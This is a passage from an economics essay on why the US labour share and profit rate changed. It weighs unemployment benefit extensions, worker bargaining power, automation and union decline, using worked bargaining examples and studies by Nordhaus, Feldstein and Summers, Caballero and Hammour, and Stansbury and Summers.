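In December 2013 Congress did not renew the extensions of unemployment benefits, which then ranged from 0 to 47 weeks depending on the state, so they ended in every state at once. Hagedorn, Manovskii and Mitman (2015), in *The Impact of Unemployment Benefit Extensions on Employment*, compared places on either side of state borders, where local economies should be similar but benefits had shrunk by different amounts. They estimated that the cut put 2.1 million more people in work in 2014, more than 1.1 million of whom would otherwise have been neither working nor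 looking for a job.

The reported effect is a rise in employment of 0.019 log points for every 1% cut in the duration of benefits. Taken literally, that is a 1.9% rise, which would imply far more than 2.1 million jobs. An increase of 0.019% fits the jobs figure, because halving the duration would then raise employment by a little over 1%.

Studies of individual job seekers find that longer unemployment benefits have only a small effect on unemployment. If the total effect is large, most of it must come from employers creating fewer jobs because they face higher wage demands. Manovskii (2017) therefore separates the effect of benefits on how hard people search for work from their effect on the whole labour market.

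Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis (2019), in *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions*, used errors in state unemployment estimates to measure how longer benefits affect unemployment. The length of benefits depended on early estimates of each state's unemployment rate, which statisticians later revised, so some states gave extra weeks only because the first estimate was too high. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared these states with others whose true unemployment was similar and found that the extra weeks had little effect on unemployment. They concluded that the entire expansion of benefits in the Great Recession raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

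The estimates of 2.1 million jobs and 0.3 percentage points are closer than they look, because many of the 2.1 million people would not have counted as unemployed. The rest, just under a million, are about 0.6% of the labour force. That is still twice the upper limit found by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, and it comes from a smaller change in benefits.

The smaller estimate is more convincing for temporary extensions, since an error in a survey has little to do with a state's economic prospects. Border comparisons assume that neighbouring counties differ only in their benefits. Dieterle, Bartalotti and Brummet (2016), in *Revisiting the Effects of Unemployment Insurance Extensions on Unemployment*, relaxed that assumption by allowing conditions to change with distance from the border, and found no evidence of a large jump in unemployment there. But an extension caused by a survey error may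 not last long, so a firm deciding whether to create a job for several years could reasonably ignore it and still react to a permanent rise in benefits. The dispute continues. Hagedorn and colleagues published their study in a journal in 2025, reporting that employment growth accelerated sharply in the states that lost the most weeks of benefits.

### When a wage push lowers the labour share

Over a decade or two, firms can replace their machines with different kinds or close down. Caballero and Hammour (1998) argue in *Jobless growth* that this is how workers in continental Europe lost their gains of the 1970s.

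Their argument starts from the fact that a firm has to pay for its machines before it bargains over wages with the people who will run them. Suppose the machines in the example are worthless without the firm's present workers. The firm can no longer save the 25 they cost by refusing a deal, so the two sides bargain over 100 − 50 = 50. With worker power at 0.5, the wage is 75 and the firm gets 25, just enough to cover its machines. If worker power rises to 0.6, the wage rises to 80 and the firm gets 20. It will keep the machines running, since 20 is better than nothing, but it will not replace them when they wear out.

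Investment resumes only when the firm can expect 25 again. If technology stays the same, unemployment must rise until workers' outside option falls from 50 to 37.5. The wage is then back at 75, and the lasting result of workers' extra power is higher unemployment. Laws that make dismissals expensive have a similar effect, because they increase what a firm loses if it parts with its workers.

Firms can also protect themselves by choosing equipment that needs fewer workers. Caballero and Hammour modelled the French economy, where worker protection expanded between 1968 and the mid-1980s, and calculated the long-run result with and without this choice.

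| | Late 1960s | Later institutions, same technology | Later institutions, new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 69.2% | 71.2% | 63.9% |
| Unemployment | 2.7% | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Capital-output ratio | 2.54 | 2.50 | 2.85 |
| Pay per worker, adjusted for trend growth | 100 | 102 | 98 |

When firms can change technology, the labour share ends 5 points below its starting level. Pay also ends slightly lower, because high unemployment weakens workers' outside option and firms keep outdated equipment for longer, which reduces productivity. The rate of profit falls at first and then recovers. France followed roughly this path. Its labour share rose from about 67% to 72% in the 1970s and then fell to 62%, while the capital-output ratio climbed.

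Caballero and Hammour chose the size of the changes in worker protection to produce an unemployment rate of about 12%, so the unemployment figures don't independently support the theory. The fall in the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which they set at 6. They defend this value by distinguishing new equipment from old. They estimate an elasticity between 0 and 0.75 for the whole French capital stock, but between 2.4 and 6.5 for new equipment alone, using a method they call "very crude" for the latter.

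An elasticity of 6 is far above the estimates for the United States. By the formula in the previous section, if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital, a labour share of 65% falls to just under 54% with an elasticity of 6 but rises to 65.4% with an elasticity of 0.8. Similarly, Grossman and Oberfield point out that where firms choose employment freely, a union wage raises the labour share only if the elasticity is below 1. Caballero and Hammour note that the capital-output ratio stayed flat in the United States but rose in France, so their mechanism explains France better than the United States.

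Blanchard and Giavazzi doubt that firms' reaction to the wage push of the early 1970s explains even the French case. By the early 1990s, European wages had grown much less than productivity since 1970, so they ask why firms would still be reacting. One possible answer comes from Caballero and Hammour's model, in which wages grow slowly once unemployment has risen and firms have changed their equipment. Firms would still avoid hiring because of dismissal costs, which do not appear in wages.

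Blanchard and Giavazzi's own explanation is that European workers lost bargaining power in the 1980s. Their model has no capital, so firms cannot replace workers with machines. The long-run adjustment comes instead from firms entering and leaving the market.

Suppose a job produces 100, the outside option is 80 and worker power is 0.4. The wage is 88 and profit is 12, which is just enough for firms to overcome the barriers to entering the market. If worker power falls to 0.2, the wage drops to 84 and profit rises to 16. The higher profit attracts new firms, whose competition reduces markups (the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit) and creates jobs. Lower unemployment raises the outside option, and entry stops when the outside option reaches 85. The wage is then back to 88 (85 + 0.2 × 15), but unemployment is lower than at the start. A stronger union has the opposite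 effect, so in this model workers can't permanently raise the labour share by bargaining harder.

Blanchard and Giavazzi's model predicts that the labour share will eventually recover as new firms enter, but the US labour share is at a record low more than forty years after the conservative retrenchment began. Anyone who attributes this to workers' loss of power has to explain why competition has not restored the labour share. Workers may have kept losing power, or entry may have become harder for new firms.

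### How automation and bargaining affect each other

A wage push can lead firms to automate new tasks, as Zeira's cost rule implies, and so lower the labour share even with an elasticity below 1. Jacobo includes this response in the 2022 model, in which firms invest in replacing workers whom labour institutions have made "overpriced".

Unions may delay automation by resisting new machines, in which case their decline speeds it up. Technology can also weaken unions. Grossman and Oberfield describe a theory in which new technology improves the outside options of skilled workers, who then have less reason to stay in a union with unskilled colleagues.

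Machines can reduce wages before anyone installs them. If a firm could earn a profit of 10 by automating a job, it will not accept less than 10 from employing a worker. The two then bargain only over the surplus above 10, so the wage in the original example becomes 50 + 0.4 × (25 − 10) = 56 instead of 60. The labour share falls by 4 points and profit rises from 15 to 19. A cut in worker power from 0.4 to 0.24 would have had the same effect on pay and profit.

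Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*, estimate how much the threat of automation has mattered in the United States. In their model, a firm with an unfilled vacancy can either keep looking for a worker or pay for a robot. The option to automate strengthens the firm in wage negotiations, but it also makes a vacancy more valuable, because the firm can automate the job if it finds nobody. Firms therefore create more vacancies, and people fill some of them. With parameters estimated from US data for 1985 to 2018, this effect outweighs the jobs lost to robots, so automation raises employment. They calculate that without changes in automation, the labour share would have been about 59.5% at the end of 2018 instead of 56%. Automation would then account for half of the 7-point fall since 2000.

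That estimate is weak evidence about the long-run decline. Leduc and Liu infer automation from unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity rather than observing it directly. None of the four kinds of disturbance in their model is a loss of worker power, so if unions' decline held down pay, they could wrongly attribute the effect to automation. In the next version of the research, *Robots or Workers?* (2020), they say that their model concerns the labour share's movements over the business cycle "instead of its trends".

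Leduc and Liu have better support for the claim that automation differs from a simple loss of bargaining power. When they remove robots from their model and lower worker power instead, unemployment and vacancies fluctuate less than in the full model. The labour share then rises in some booms, whereas it falls in the full model. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024), the journal version, keeps the focus on business cycles.

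Evidence on particular occupations and places suggests that the threat of automation lowers wages. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, finds that Americans earn less in occupations that are easier to automate, even where firms have not adopted the technology, and that the difference is greater where unions are stronger. The bargaining formula implies the same pattern, since a threat worth 10 to the firm costs workers 4 when their bargaining power is 0.4 and 2 when it is 0.2. Easily automated occupations may also pay less for other reasons, such as foreign competition.

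Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, studies German manufacturers and finds that exposure to robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs in parts of eastern Germany where unions were weaker. This seems to be the opposite of Arnoud's finding, but Byambasuren measures the gap between pay and what an additional worker produces, while Arnoud measures pay itself. Strong unions might keep that gap from widening and still have to accept lower wages than they would without the threat of automation.

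### What each cause predicts

The capital-output ratio is the clearest way to distinguish automation from weaker worker power. Automation raises the ratio, while cheaper labour gives firms no reason to use more capital per unit of output and may lead them to use less. Low interest rates can also raise the ratio, so a rise alone does not prove that automation is the cause.

Unemployment is less useful for choosing between the two explanations. Weaker worker power should eventually reduce unemployment, although in one variant of Blanchard and Giavazzi's model it rises first. Findings on automation differ, with employment falling in the long run in Jacobo's 2022 model but rising in Leduc and Liu's estimates.

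| | More automation | Weaker worker power |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Falls | Falls at first; ambiguous later, as new firms enter or existing firms switch back to using more labour |
| Pure profit share, before tax | Ambiguous: unchanged under full competition, higher if the threat of automation holds down pay | Rises at first; ambiguous later, because new firms may compete it away |
| Rate of profit, before tax | Ambiguous: unchanged if savers supply enough capital at the old return, otherwise higher | Rises at first; ambiguous later |
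| Unemployment | Ambiguous | Ambiguous at first; falls later |
| Vacancies | Ambiguous: robots fill some, but the option to automate encourages firms to create more | Rise |
| Capital-output ratio | Rises | Unchanged or falls |

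## 1960 to 1979: expanding welfare, falling profits, rising unemployment

In the 1960s and 1970s Congress expanded almost every part of the welfare state. Federal payments to individuals grew from less than 5% of GDP in 1960 to about 9% in 1979.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1961 | Congress lets states pay Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash benefit for poor families, to families with an unemployed parent |
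| 1964 | The Economic Opportunity Act opens President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty, with just under $1 billion for its first year |
| 1965 | Congress creates Medicare, health insurance for people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid, health insurance for the poor |
| 1968 | The federal minimum wage reaches $1.60 an hour, up from $1.00 in 1960 |
| 1970 | Congress adds up to 13 weeks of unemployment benefits for times of high unemployment |
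| 1970–72 | Social Security pensions rise by 15%, 10% and 20%, or 52% in all, while consumer prices rise by about 14% |
| 1975 | Social Security pensions begin to rise automatically with prices, and unemployment benefits temporarily last up to 65 weeks |

AFDC supported about 3 million people in 1960 and about 11 million in 1975.

Unions had meanwhile won protection against inflation. Jacobo traces this protection to a 1948 contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers that raised wages automatically with consumer prices. The next contract, in 1950, added pensions, health insurance and a promised 20% rise in living standards. By the early 1960s more than half of union contracts had a cost-of-living clause, and many non-union firms followed the same pattern.

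However, some labour institutions weakened. Union density outside agriculture fell from a peak of nearly 35% in the 1950s to a little over 25% in the mid-1970s, according to Dollars & Sense's *That ’70s Crisis*. The purchasing power of the minimum wage rose 36% from 1960 to 1968, then fell 13% by 1979. Public assistance reached more people, but according to Shaikh's *Who Pays for the “Welfare” in the Welfare State?* (2003), its real value per recipient was 20% lower in 1980 than in 1970.

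### The wage-push explanation

*The Decline of the Rate of Profit in the Postwar US Economy* (2016) describes a "wage-push profit squeeze" as the most common explanation of falling profits among radical economists. In 1982, Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis gave a version centred on the welfare state. They defined the "citizen wage" as the part of people's consumption that the state provides to them as citizens, whether or not they sell their labour. By their estimate, it made up about 13% of workers' consumption in 1955 and 27% in 1977.

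In the bargaining model of the previous section, a higher citizen wage lowers profits by improving workers' outside option. The job in the earlier example produces 100, with a wage of 60 and a pure profit of 15. If anyone who left the job could receive the whole 14-percentage-point increase in the citizen wage, the outside option would rise by about 8.4. The wage would then rise by 5, and pure profit would fall by a third, to 10.

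That is an upper limit, since much of the citizen wage does little to reduce what workers lose when a job ends. A 35-year-old welder cannot claim Medicare or a pension by quitting, and a benefit that people receive both in and out of work does not change the loss. Unemployment insurance, food stamps, Medicaid and AFDC matter more for wage bargaining, but they account for only part of the increase.

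Jacobo adds that government policy kept unemployment from holding down wages as much as it usually does. If the government supports the jobless and spends more to revive demand, profits can stay low for longer.

Thomas Weisskopf offered a way to check the wage-push theory in 1979. He split the rate of profit into three parts:

rate of profit = profit share × capacity utilisation × (capacity output ÷ capital)

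Capacity utilisation is actual output as a fraction of what firms could produce with their equipment. Henley explains in *Labour's Share and Profitability Crisis in the United States* that Weisskopf used this method to compare three Marxist theories of crisis. In the first, workers' bargaining power reduces the profit share. In the second, weak demand leaves capacity idle, and in the third, heavy investment ties up more capital for each unit of capacity. At full capacity, the furniture maker from the first section has a rate of profit of 28% × 1 × 0.5 = 14%. If it loses a tenth of its sales and its profit share stays the same, the rate falls to 12.6%.

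Weisskopf attributed nearly all of the long-run decline in the profit rate up to 1975 to a falling profit share, which seems to support the wage-push theory. But he described workers' success as mostly defensive. Consumer prices were rising faster than the prices of what American corporations produced, and workers protected themselves from this better than owners did. The decomposition also can't show why the profit share fell, since slower productivity growth or foreign competition could have reduced it without any gain in worker power.

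### Were profits really falling?

Economists at the time disagreed about whether there was a lasting decline in profitability. *The Falling Share of Profits* (Nordhaus 1974) and *Is the Rate of Profit Falling?* (Feldstein and Summers 1977) both studied nonfinancial corporations. Both counted interest with profits, so that a shift from equity to debt would not look like a loss for capital, and calculated depreciation at current prices.

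The table shows their rates of profit before tax. The shares and capital-output ratios follow from Nordhaus's figures for income and capital.

| | 1960 | 1966 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits and interest as a share of net income, before tax | 18.1% | 23.1% | 17.5% |
| Capital-output ratio, using net income | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Rate of profit, Nordhaus | 12.0% | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| Rate of profit, Feldstein and Summers | 9.9% | 13.4% | 8.6% |
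| Unemployment rate | 5.5% | 3.8% | 4.9% |

Feldstein and Summers find lower rates partly because they include land in the value of capital. The two studies still report similar falls from 1966 to 1973, 35% in one and 36% in the other, but they differ on the cause and on whether the fall would last.

In Feldstein and Summers's data, which end in 1976, the rate of profit averaged 11.5% from 1948 to 1969 and 7.9% from 1970 to 1976, with a low of 6.4% in 1974. A straight line fitted to all the years falls by 0.14 percentage points a year, but random variation could produce such a slope. Allowing for the gap between actual and potential output halves the decline to 0.07 points a year, with a standard error of 0.08. There is no downward trend when the 1970s are excluded.

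They did find that returns in the 1970s were about 1.6 percentage points lower than low capacity utilisation would explain. The result was only marginally significant, and they warned against taking it at face value, because years singled out for their low profits will tend to look unusual. They blamed the low returns on price controls, the oil shock and inflation, and expected profits to recover.

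Their evidence is strong against a steady decline since the 1940s, but weaker against a large fall after the mid-1960s. After they adjust for the business cycle, the average rate of profit still drops from 11.8% before 1970 to 9.2% afterwards. The unadjusted drop is 3.6 points, so the cycle accounts for only about 1 point of it. Profits also stayed low into the early 1980s, longer than a random dip would probably last. Barkai and Benzell (2018), in *70 Years of US Corporate Profits*, find that pure profit also declined from 1946 to the early 1980s, although such estimates depend on the assumed normal return to capital.

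The size of the fall in the profit share depends heavily on the starting year. Between 1966 and 1973, both boom years, the lower profit share accounts for about two thirds of the fall in Nordhaus's rate of profit, and the higher capital-output ratio accounts for the rest. Between 1960 and 1973, however, the profit share hardly changed. This second comparison understates the decline because the economy was entering a recession in 1960, but it shows that much of the later fall reversed the exceptional profits of the mid-1960s.

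### Nordhaus's alternative: cheaper capital

Nordhaus accepted that the decline was real, but he didn't think workers had caused it. After the crash of 1929, investors wanted a high return to compensate for the risk of another depression. As that fear faded, they accepted less. Nordhaus estimated that the cost of capital, the after-tax return that lenders and shareholders require, fell from 11% in 1948–50 to 5% in the late 1950s. Tax cuts also reduced the before-tax profit firms needed to provide a given return. Competition could then push prices down until profits just covered the lower cost of capital.

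This explanation requires an elasticity of substitution below 1, and Nordhaus estimates it at only 0.02. His figures do not show pressure on pure profit. Prices had averaged 5.0% above full cost, including the cost of capital, since 1958, and were still 4.3% above it in 1973.

Nordhaus's explanation, that cheaper capital lowered profits, does not fit the timing well. Most of the fall in the cost of capital came before 1960, and from the late 1950s the cost stayed between 4% and 7%. But the after-tax rate of profit fell by 4.5 points, from 9.9% in 1966 to 5.4% in 1973, which is more than the whole of that 3-point range. Cheaper capital therefore explains the early 1950s better than the years after 1966. Nordhaus also thought it "quite implausible" that profit margins outside the energy sector would return to their mid-1960s level. Feldstein and Summers were right to expect a recovery, although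 it took longer than they suggested.

### Who paid for the welfare state?

Bowles and Gintis claimed that the state had brought about a "substantial redistribution from capital to labor". Shaikh tested this by comparing the benefits that wage and salary earners received with the taxes they paid. He assigned programmes such as Social Security and housing entirely to workers, and divided income taxes and spending on schools, hospitals and parks according to labour's share of personal income. Shaikh and Tonak, in *The Rise and Fall of the Welfare State*, call the difference between benefits and taxes the "net social wage".

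During the postwar boom, US workers paid more in taxes than they received in benefits, by about 1.2% of GDP. The balance turned in their favour only in the 1970s, when rising unemployment increased benefit payments and reduced tax receipts. From 1952 to 1997, workers' net loss averaged 0.33% of GDP. The state therefore did not redistribute income from capital to labour through taxes and benefits before 1970, though it may have done so by other means.

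This is a good reply to the claim about redistribution, but it doesn't refute the argument about bargaining. Suppose that, in the example above, unemployment is 5% and the government raises the income of unemployed people by 5. A tax of 0.26 on each employed worker pays for the whole increase. The benefit still improves every worker's outside option, so the cost of employing someone rises from 60 to 63.2, and pure profit falls from 15 to 11.8 even though workers as a group financed the benefit.

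Shaikh's comparison with other countries is harder to reconcile with the institutional explanation. During the boom the net social wage was 5.5% of GDP in Britain, 4% in Germany, about 2.5% in Canada and Australia, and 0.4% in Sweden. Growth slowed in all of them, and also in the United States despite its small welfare state. Germany grew faster than Sweden or the United States despite its larger transfers. But growth and profitability are different, and a country with low benefits can still have a profit squeeze if those benefits rise quickly.

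### Productivity, oil, imports and inflation

On Feldstein and Summers's figures, the rate of profit fell from 13.7% in 1965 to 8.1% in 1970. President Richard Nixon imposed wage and price controls in August 1971, and the Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, so neither can have caused this fall, though both may have kept profits down afterwards.

Slower productivity growth fits the earlier date better. Nordhaus reports that Arthur Okun and George Perry attributed labour's larger share in 1966–69 mainly to a sag in productivity, and partly to an unusual rise in real wages in 1968. The slowdown later became much worse, with growth in output per hour falling from nearly 3% a year before 1973 to little more than 1% a year from 1973 to 1979.

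A productivity slowdown reduces the profit share only if wage growth doesn't slow as well. If contracts raise real pay by 2.5% in a year when output per hour grows by 1%, a labour share of 65% rises to 66%. Long union contracts make it more likely that wage growth will slow later than productivity growth, so labour institutions can turn a slowdown they didn't cause into a profit squeeze.

They can do the same with oil prices. Cost-of-living clauses tie wages to the prices of what workers buy rather than what their employers sell. Suppose more expensive imported oil helps raise consumer prices by 10%, while the price of American firms' own output rises by 8%. If wages are fully protected against inflation, they also rise by 10%, and a labour share of 65% climbs to 66.2%. Workers are no better off, but their employers have absorbed the higher price of oil. Weisskopf described this kind of defensive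 success.

Commenting on Nordhaus's paper, the economist Nicholas Kaldor suggested that foreign firms might be setting prices, and said he wouldn't be surprised if Sony was the price leader for colour televisions worldwide. An American manufacturer with higher costs would then have to accept a lower margin, whatever its workers did. But imports were only about 5% of GDP in 1970, and the United States exported more goods than it imported until 1971. Foreign competition is a more plausible influence on the late 1970s, when imports approached 10% of GDP, than on the initial fall. Separating manufacturing from the rest of the economy would be a useful test, as Michael Wachter suggested in the discussion of Feldstein and Summers's paper. He suspected that the 1970s decline was concentrated in manufacturing.

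Inflation may also have led firms to set their prices too low. Suppose the furniture maker buys wood for 100, spends 50 on labour and sells the chairs for 165. It records a profit of 15. If the next batch of wood costs 110, the real profit is only 5, because 10 of the 15 is needed to replace the wood. A firm that keeps adding the same margin to its old costs will earn less in real terms as inflation speeds up, and may not notice. When Nordhaus assumed that firms set prices this way, the unexplained shortfall in profits from 1968 to 1973 shrank by nearly half. Feldstein and Summers tested a similar idea by adding the difference between reported and real profitability to their equations. The effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

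Weak demand best explains the low profits of the mid-1970s. Schultze (1975), in *Falling Profits, Rising Profit Margins, and the Full-Employment Profit Rate*, found that prices had risen faster than normal labour costs since 1972, including during the recession. He calculated that these margins would have produced very large profits at full employment, so profits were low because firms were selling too little. Feldstein and Summers's figures are consistent with this, since their adjustment for the business cycle raises the 1975 profit rate from 6.9% to 10.3%.

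Rising worker power is most convincing as an explanation for the late 1960s, when unemployment was below 4%. Even then, the tight labour market may have improved workers' outside options more than the new welfare programmes did. The evidence for the 1970s is more mixed, because cost-of-living clauses and longer unemployment benefits helped workers while union density and the real minimum wage declined.

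### Why unemployment rose

According to Shaikh's figures, US unemployment averaged 4.9% in 1961–72 and 7.0% in 1975–82. Unemployment in good years rose by a similar amount, from 3.5% in 1969 to 4.9% in 1973 and 5.8% in 1979.

Unemployment rose from 4.9% in 1973 to 8.5% in 1975, too suddenly for demographic change to explain and, on most estimates, by too much for benefits to explain. Congress extended unemployment insurance to 65 weeks largely in response to the recession. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that even the much longer extensions after 2008 added at most 0.3 percentage points to unemployment. A collapse in demand after the oil shock explains the timing and size of the rise much better.

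Demography contributed to the gradual rise in unemployment from one good year to the next. Baby boomers were entering the labour market, and young people change jobs often and spend more time looking for work. Workers under 25 made up about 17% of the labour force in 1960 and 24% in 1979. In 1979 about 12% of them were unemployed, compared with about 4% of older workers. Their larger share therefore added roughly half a percentage point to the unemployment rate (7% of the labour force times a gap of 8 points). Less than half of the growth in their share came after 1969, so it explains only a small part of the rise in unemployment after that year.

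Benefits and a profit squeeze may therefore have contributed to the rise in unemployment. The order of events fits search theory, since profits fell after 1965 and unemployment began to rise in 1970. But spending on the Vietnam War had pushed unemployment unusually low by 1969, so later rates look high compared with that year. European workers had more social protection than American workers, yet Shaikh gives Europe's average unemployment rate in 1961–72 as 2.6%, about half the American rate. European unemployment later rose well above the American rate, so generous benefits may prolong unemployment after a shock even if they don't start it.

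### What technology can explain

Automation was already a public concern in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Jacobo, the government responded by supporting workers who lost their jobs to machines, without restricting automation. Jacobo argues that this made labour costs rise faster, especially after 1964, and that firms responded by automating more.

The argument follows from Zeira's cost rule, and it is plausible given Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' later finding that higher wages for low-skilled workers led to more automation patents. There is less direct evidence for these two decades. Jacobo cites the rise in automation patents that Mann and Püttmann counted, but the patents they classified begin in 1976, so the counts can show that automation was increasing at the end of the period but not that it accelerated in 1964. Jacobo's other measure comes from fitting a model to profits and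 capital costs, so it isn't an independent count of machines or tasks.

Nordhaus's results also suggest that firms were slow to react to relative prices. The before-tax cost of capital fell by about a quarter between the mid-1950s and the mid-1960s, which should have encouraged automation as a rise in wages would. Yet capital per hour of labour grew barely faster than its postwar average. William Brainard, another commentator on the paper, suspected that the statistical method had produced this result, because capital per hour changes too smoothly to follow volatile prices closely. Even if firms responded little within a few years, expensive labour could still have led inventors to develop machines that came into use much later.

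Costly labour may therefore have encouraged automation, but automation alone cannot explain how incomes changed. It should have lowered labour's share, but in Nordhaus's data that share rose from 76.9% of net corporate income in 1966 to 82.5% in 1973. Employees' share of gross domestic income was also slightly higher in 1980 than in 1960. In Jacobo's model, automation can reduce the rate of profit because firms have to spend more on machines, but it also reduces the labour share.

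New tasks for workers don't explain the rise in labour's share either, since by Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate they only roughly kept pace with automation in these decades. Technology is a more plausible explanation for the rise in the capital-output ratio, which accounts for about a third of the fall in Nordhaus's rate of profit from 1966 to 1973. But labour institutions could also explain the higher ratio, since Jacobo's model predicts one when better unemployment benefits make labour more expensive.

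## 1980 to 1999: union decline, welfare cuts and recovering profits

By the late 1970s, inflation was high, profits were low and business groups were lobbying hard against unions and taxes. Over the next two decades, the federal government and the central bank withdrew much of the support that had helped workers bargain for higher wages.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1978 | A Senate filibuster kills a labour law reform that would have sped up union elections and raised the penalties for firing union supporters. Its backers reach 58 of the 60 votes they need |
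| 1979–81 | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, fights inflation with high interest rates, and its main rate reaches 19% |
| 1981 | President Ronald Reagan dismisses more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers |
| 1981 | The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act tightens the rules for AFDC and food stamps and makes extended unemployment benefits harder to get |
| 1981 | The Economic Recovery Tax Act cuts the top income tax rate from 70% to 50% and lets firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner |
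| 1981–90 | The minimum wage stays at $3.35 an hour and loses nearly a third of its purchasing power |
| 1986 | The Tax Reform Act lowers the top income tax rate to 28% and the corporate rate from 46% to 34%, and makes unemployment benefits fully taxable |
| 1996 | Welfare reform replaces AFDC with temporary aid that carries work requirements and a five-year limit |

The dismissal of striking air traffic controllers in 1981 relied on a ban on strikes by federal employees, so it gave private firms no new rights. The Supreme Court had let firms replace strikers permanently since 1938, but large employers rarely did so before the 1980s. After the dismissal, the threat of permanent replacement was credible. Strikes and lockouts involving at least 1,000 workers fell from 235 in 1979 to 17 in 1999. The recession also discouraged strikes, because unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982. High interest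 rates raised the value of the dollar, which hurt exporters in manufacturing, where unions were strong.

### How far the cuts went

The political scientist Paul Pierson found in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that many of Reagan's proposed cuts ended up much smaller. People who lose a benefit notice and vote, while each taxpayer gains little from the cut. In May 1981 the Senate voted 96 to 0 against a plan to sharply reduce pensions for early retirees. Federal payments to individuals rose from about 9% of GDP in 1979 to between 10 and 11% in 1999.

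Most of that growth went to pensions and health care for older people. Unemployment insurance, which matters more for wage bargaining, shrank. About half of unemployed people received benefits in 1980, but only about a third did in the late 1980s. Drawing on Pierson's history, Jacobo attributes the higher profits and lower unemployment after 1980 to welfare cuts. Since total welfare spending did not shrink, that argument has to rest on the cuts to particular benefits.

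Other policies supported low-paid workers. Congress raised the minimum wage to $4.25 by 1991 and $5.15 by 1997, although its purchasing power in 1999 was still more than a fifth below the 1979 level. The Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low earnings through the tax system, grew from about $2 billion in 1980 to more than $30 billion in 1999.

The credit helps poor families, but it can also raise profits, because people receive it only if they have a job. In the earlier bargaining example, the outside option is 50, the wage is 60 and pure profit is 15. A credit of 5 raises the surplus from the job from 25 to 30. The worker's income rises to 62, but the government pays 5 of that, so the wage falls to 57 and pure profit rises to 18. But the whole credit was only about 0.3% of GDP, so it can't have changed the national labour share much.

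### The decline of unions

Stansbury and Summers report in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020) that union membership peaked in the 1950s at about a third of private-sector employees. Household surveys give figures that are comparable over time from 1973 on.

| Union density | Private sector | All employees |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 24% | 24% |
| 1980 | 20% | 23% |
| 1990 | 12% | 16% |
| 2000 | 9% | 13% |
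| 2010 | 7% | 12% |
| 2019 | 6% | 10% |

The total fell less than the private-sector figure because more than a third of government employees remained in unions for most of the period.

Stansbury and Summers attribute union decline mainly to weaker labour law, weaker enforcement and employers' resistance. From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, union density fell by nearly the same proportion in manufacturing, construction, retail and several other sectors, although trade and technology affected them very differently. It also fell faster in the United States than in most other rich countries.

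Steven Davis, in a comment published with the study, gives technology and trade a larger role. Production workers in manufacturing, a heavily unionised group, shrank from 16.3% of nonfarm employees in 1977 to 6% in 2016. Davis calculates that this shift alone accounts for 17 to 25% of the fall in private-sector union density. Most of the fall therefore has other causes, but automation and imports contributed to it.

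### How much pay workers lost

A welder in a unionised car factory may earn more than an equally skilled welder in a small workshop. Economists call the extra pay a rent. In the bargaining model, it is the part of the wage above the worker's outside option. Stansbury and Summers estimate the total of these rents in nonfinancial corporations.

They use the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, to compare people with similar education, occupations and locations. They measure how much more people earn if they have a union contract, work for a firm with at least 100 employees, or work in an industry that pays better than retail. The union premium fell from about 23% in 1982 to 16% in 2019. The premium for working in a large firm and the spread of pay between industries each fell by about a third.

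Stansbury and Summers then convert these premiums into a share of all pay. If a fifth of workers have union contracts and earn 20% more than the rest, average pay is 4% higher than it would be without the premium, so 3.8% of all pay is union rent. They count the union premium in full but halve the industry and firm-size premiums, because people in well-paid industries and large firms may be more productive in ways the survey misses, or may put up with worse conditions. Halving is a rough correction, but it has some support, since pay differences between industries are on average half as large when they follow the same people from one industry to another.

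| Share of net value added | 1982 | 1986 | 1996 | 2006 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union rents | 3.0% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Large-firm rents | 3.7% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Industry rents | 5.0% | 5.6% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| All labour rents | 11.7% | 11.7% | 8.9% | 6.2% | 5.9% |

The move from factory work to services explains only about a third of the fall in union rents. If union density and the union wage premium had stayed the same within each sector from 1987 to 2016, the changing mix of sectors would have reduced union rents from 2.4% to 1.9%, but they fell to 0.9%.

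Outsourcing probably contributed. Cleaners employed directly by a profitable bank may benefit from its pay scale, which doesn't cover those employed by a contractor. The proportion of cleaners employed by business-service firms rose from less than 10% in 1970 to 25% in 2015, and among security guards it reached 35%. Stansbury and Summers also argue that shareholders put more pressure on managers to cut labour costs.

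Pay also became less sensitive to how well an industry was doing. From 1958 to 2011, a 10% rise in value added per worker in a manufacturing industry was associated with a pay rise of about 2.5%. The link was about half as strong in the 2000s as in the 1960s and 1970s.

### High profits with low unemployment and inflation

If firms earn the same rents as before but pay less of them to workers, more goes to the owners. Stansbury and Summers find that capital income and labour rents together stayed at roughly the same share of corporations' net value added from 1982 to 2016. The share going to labour rents fell by almost 6 percentage points over that time, more than enough to account for the 4.4-point fall in the same corporations' net labour share.

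Industry figures suggest that much of the labour rents workers lost went to owners. Returns to capital rose in 29 industries where labour rents fell, and these industries account for 73% of the total loss of rents from 1987 to 2016. Within manufacturing, rents fell most in the industries where imports from low-wage countries grew least, so foreign competition did not simply eliminate them. But in 21 of the 29 industries, returns to capital rose by more than labour rents fell, so something besides lost worker power must have raised profits there.

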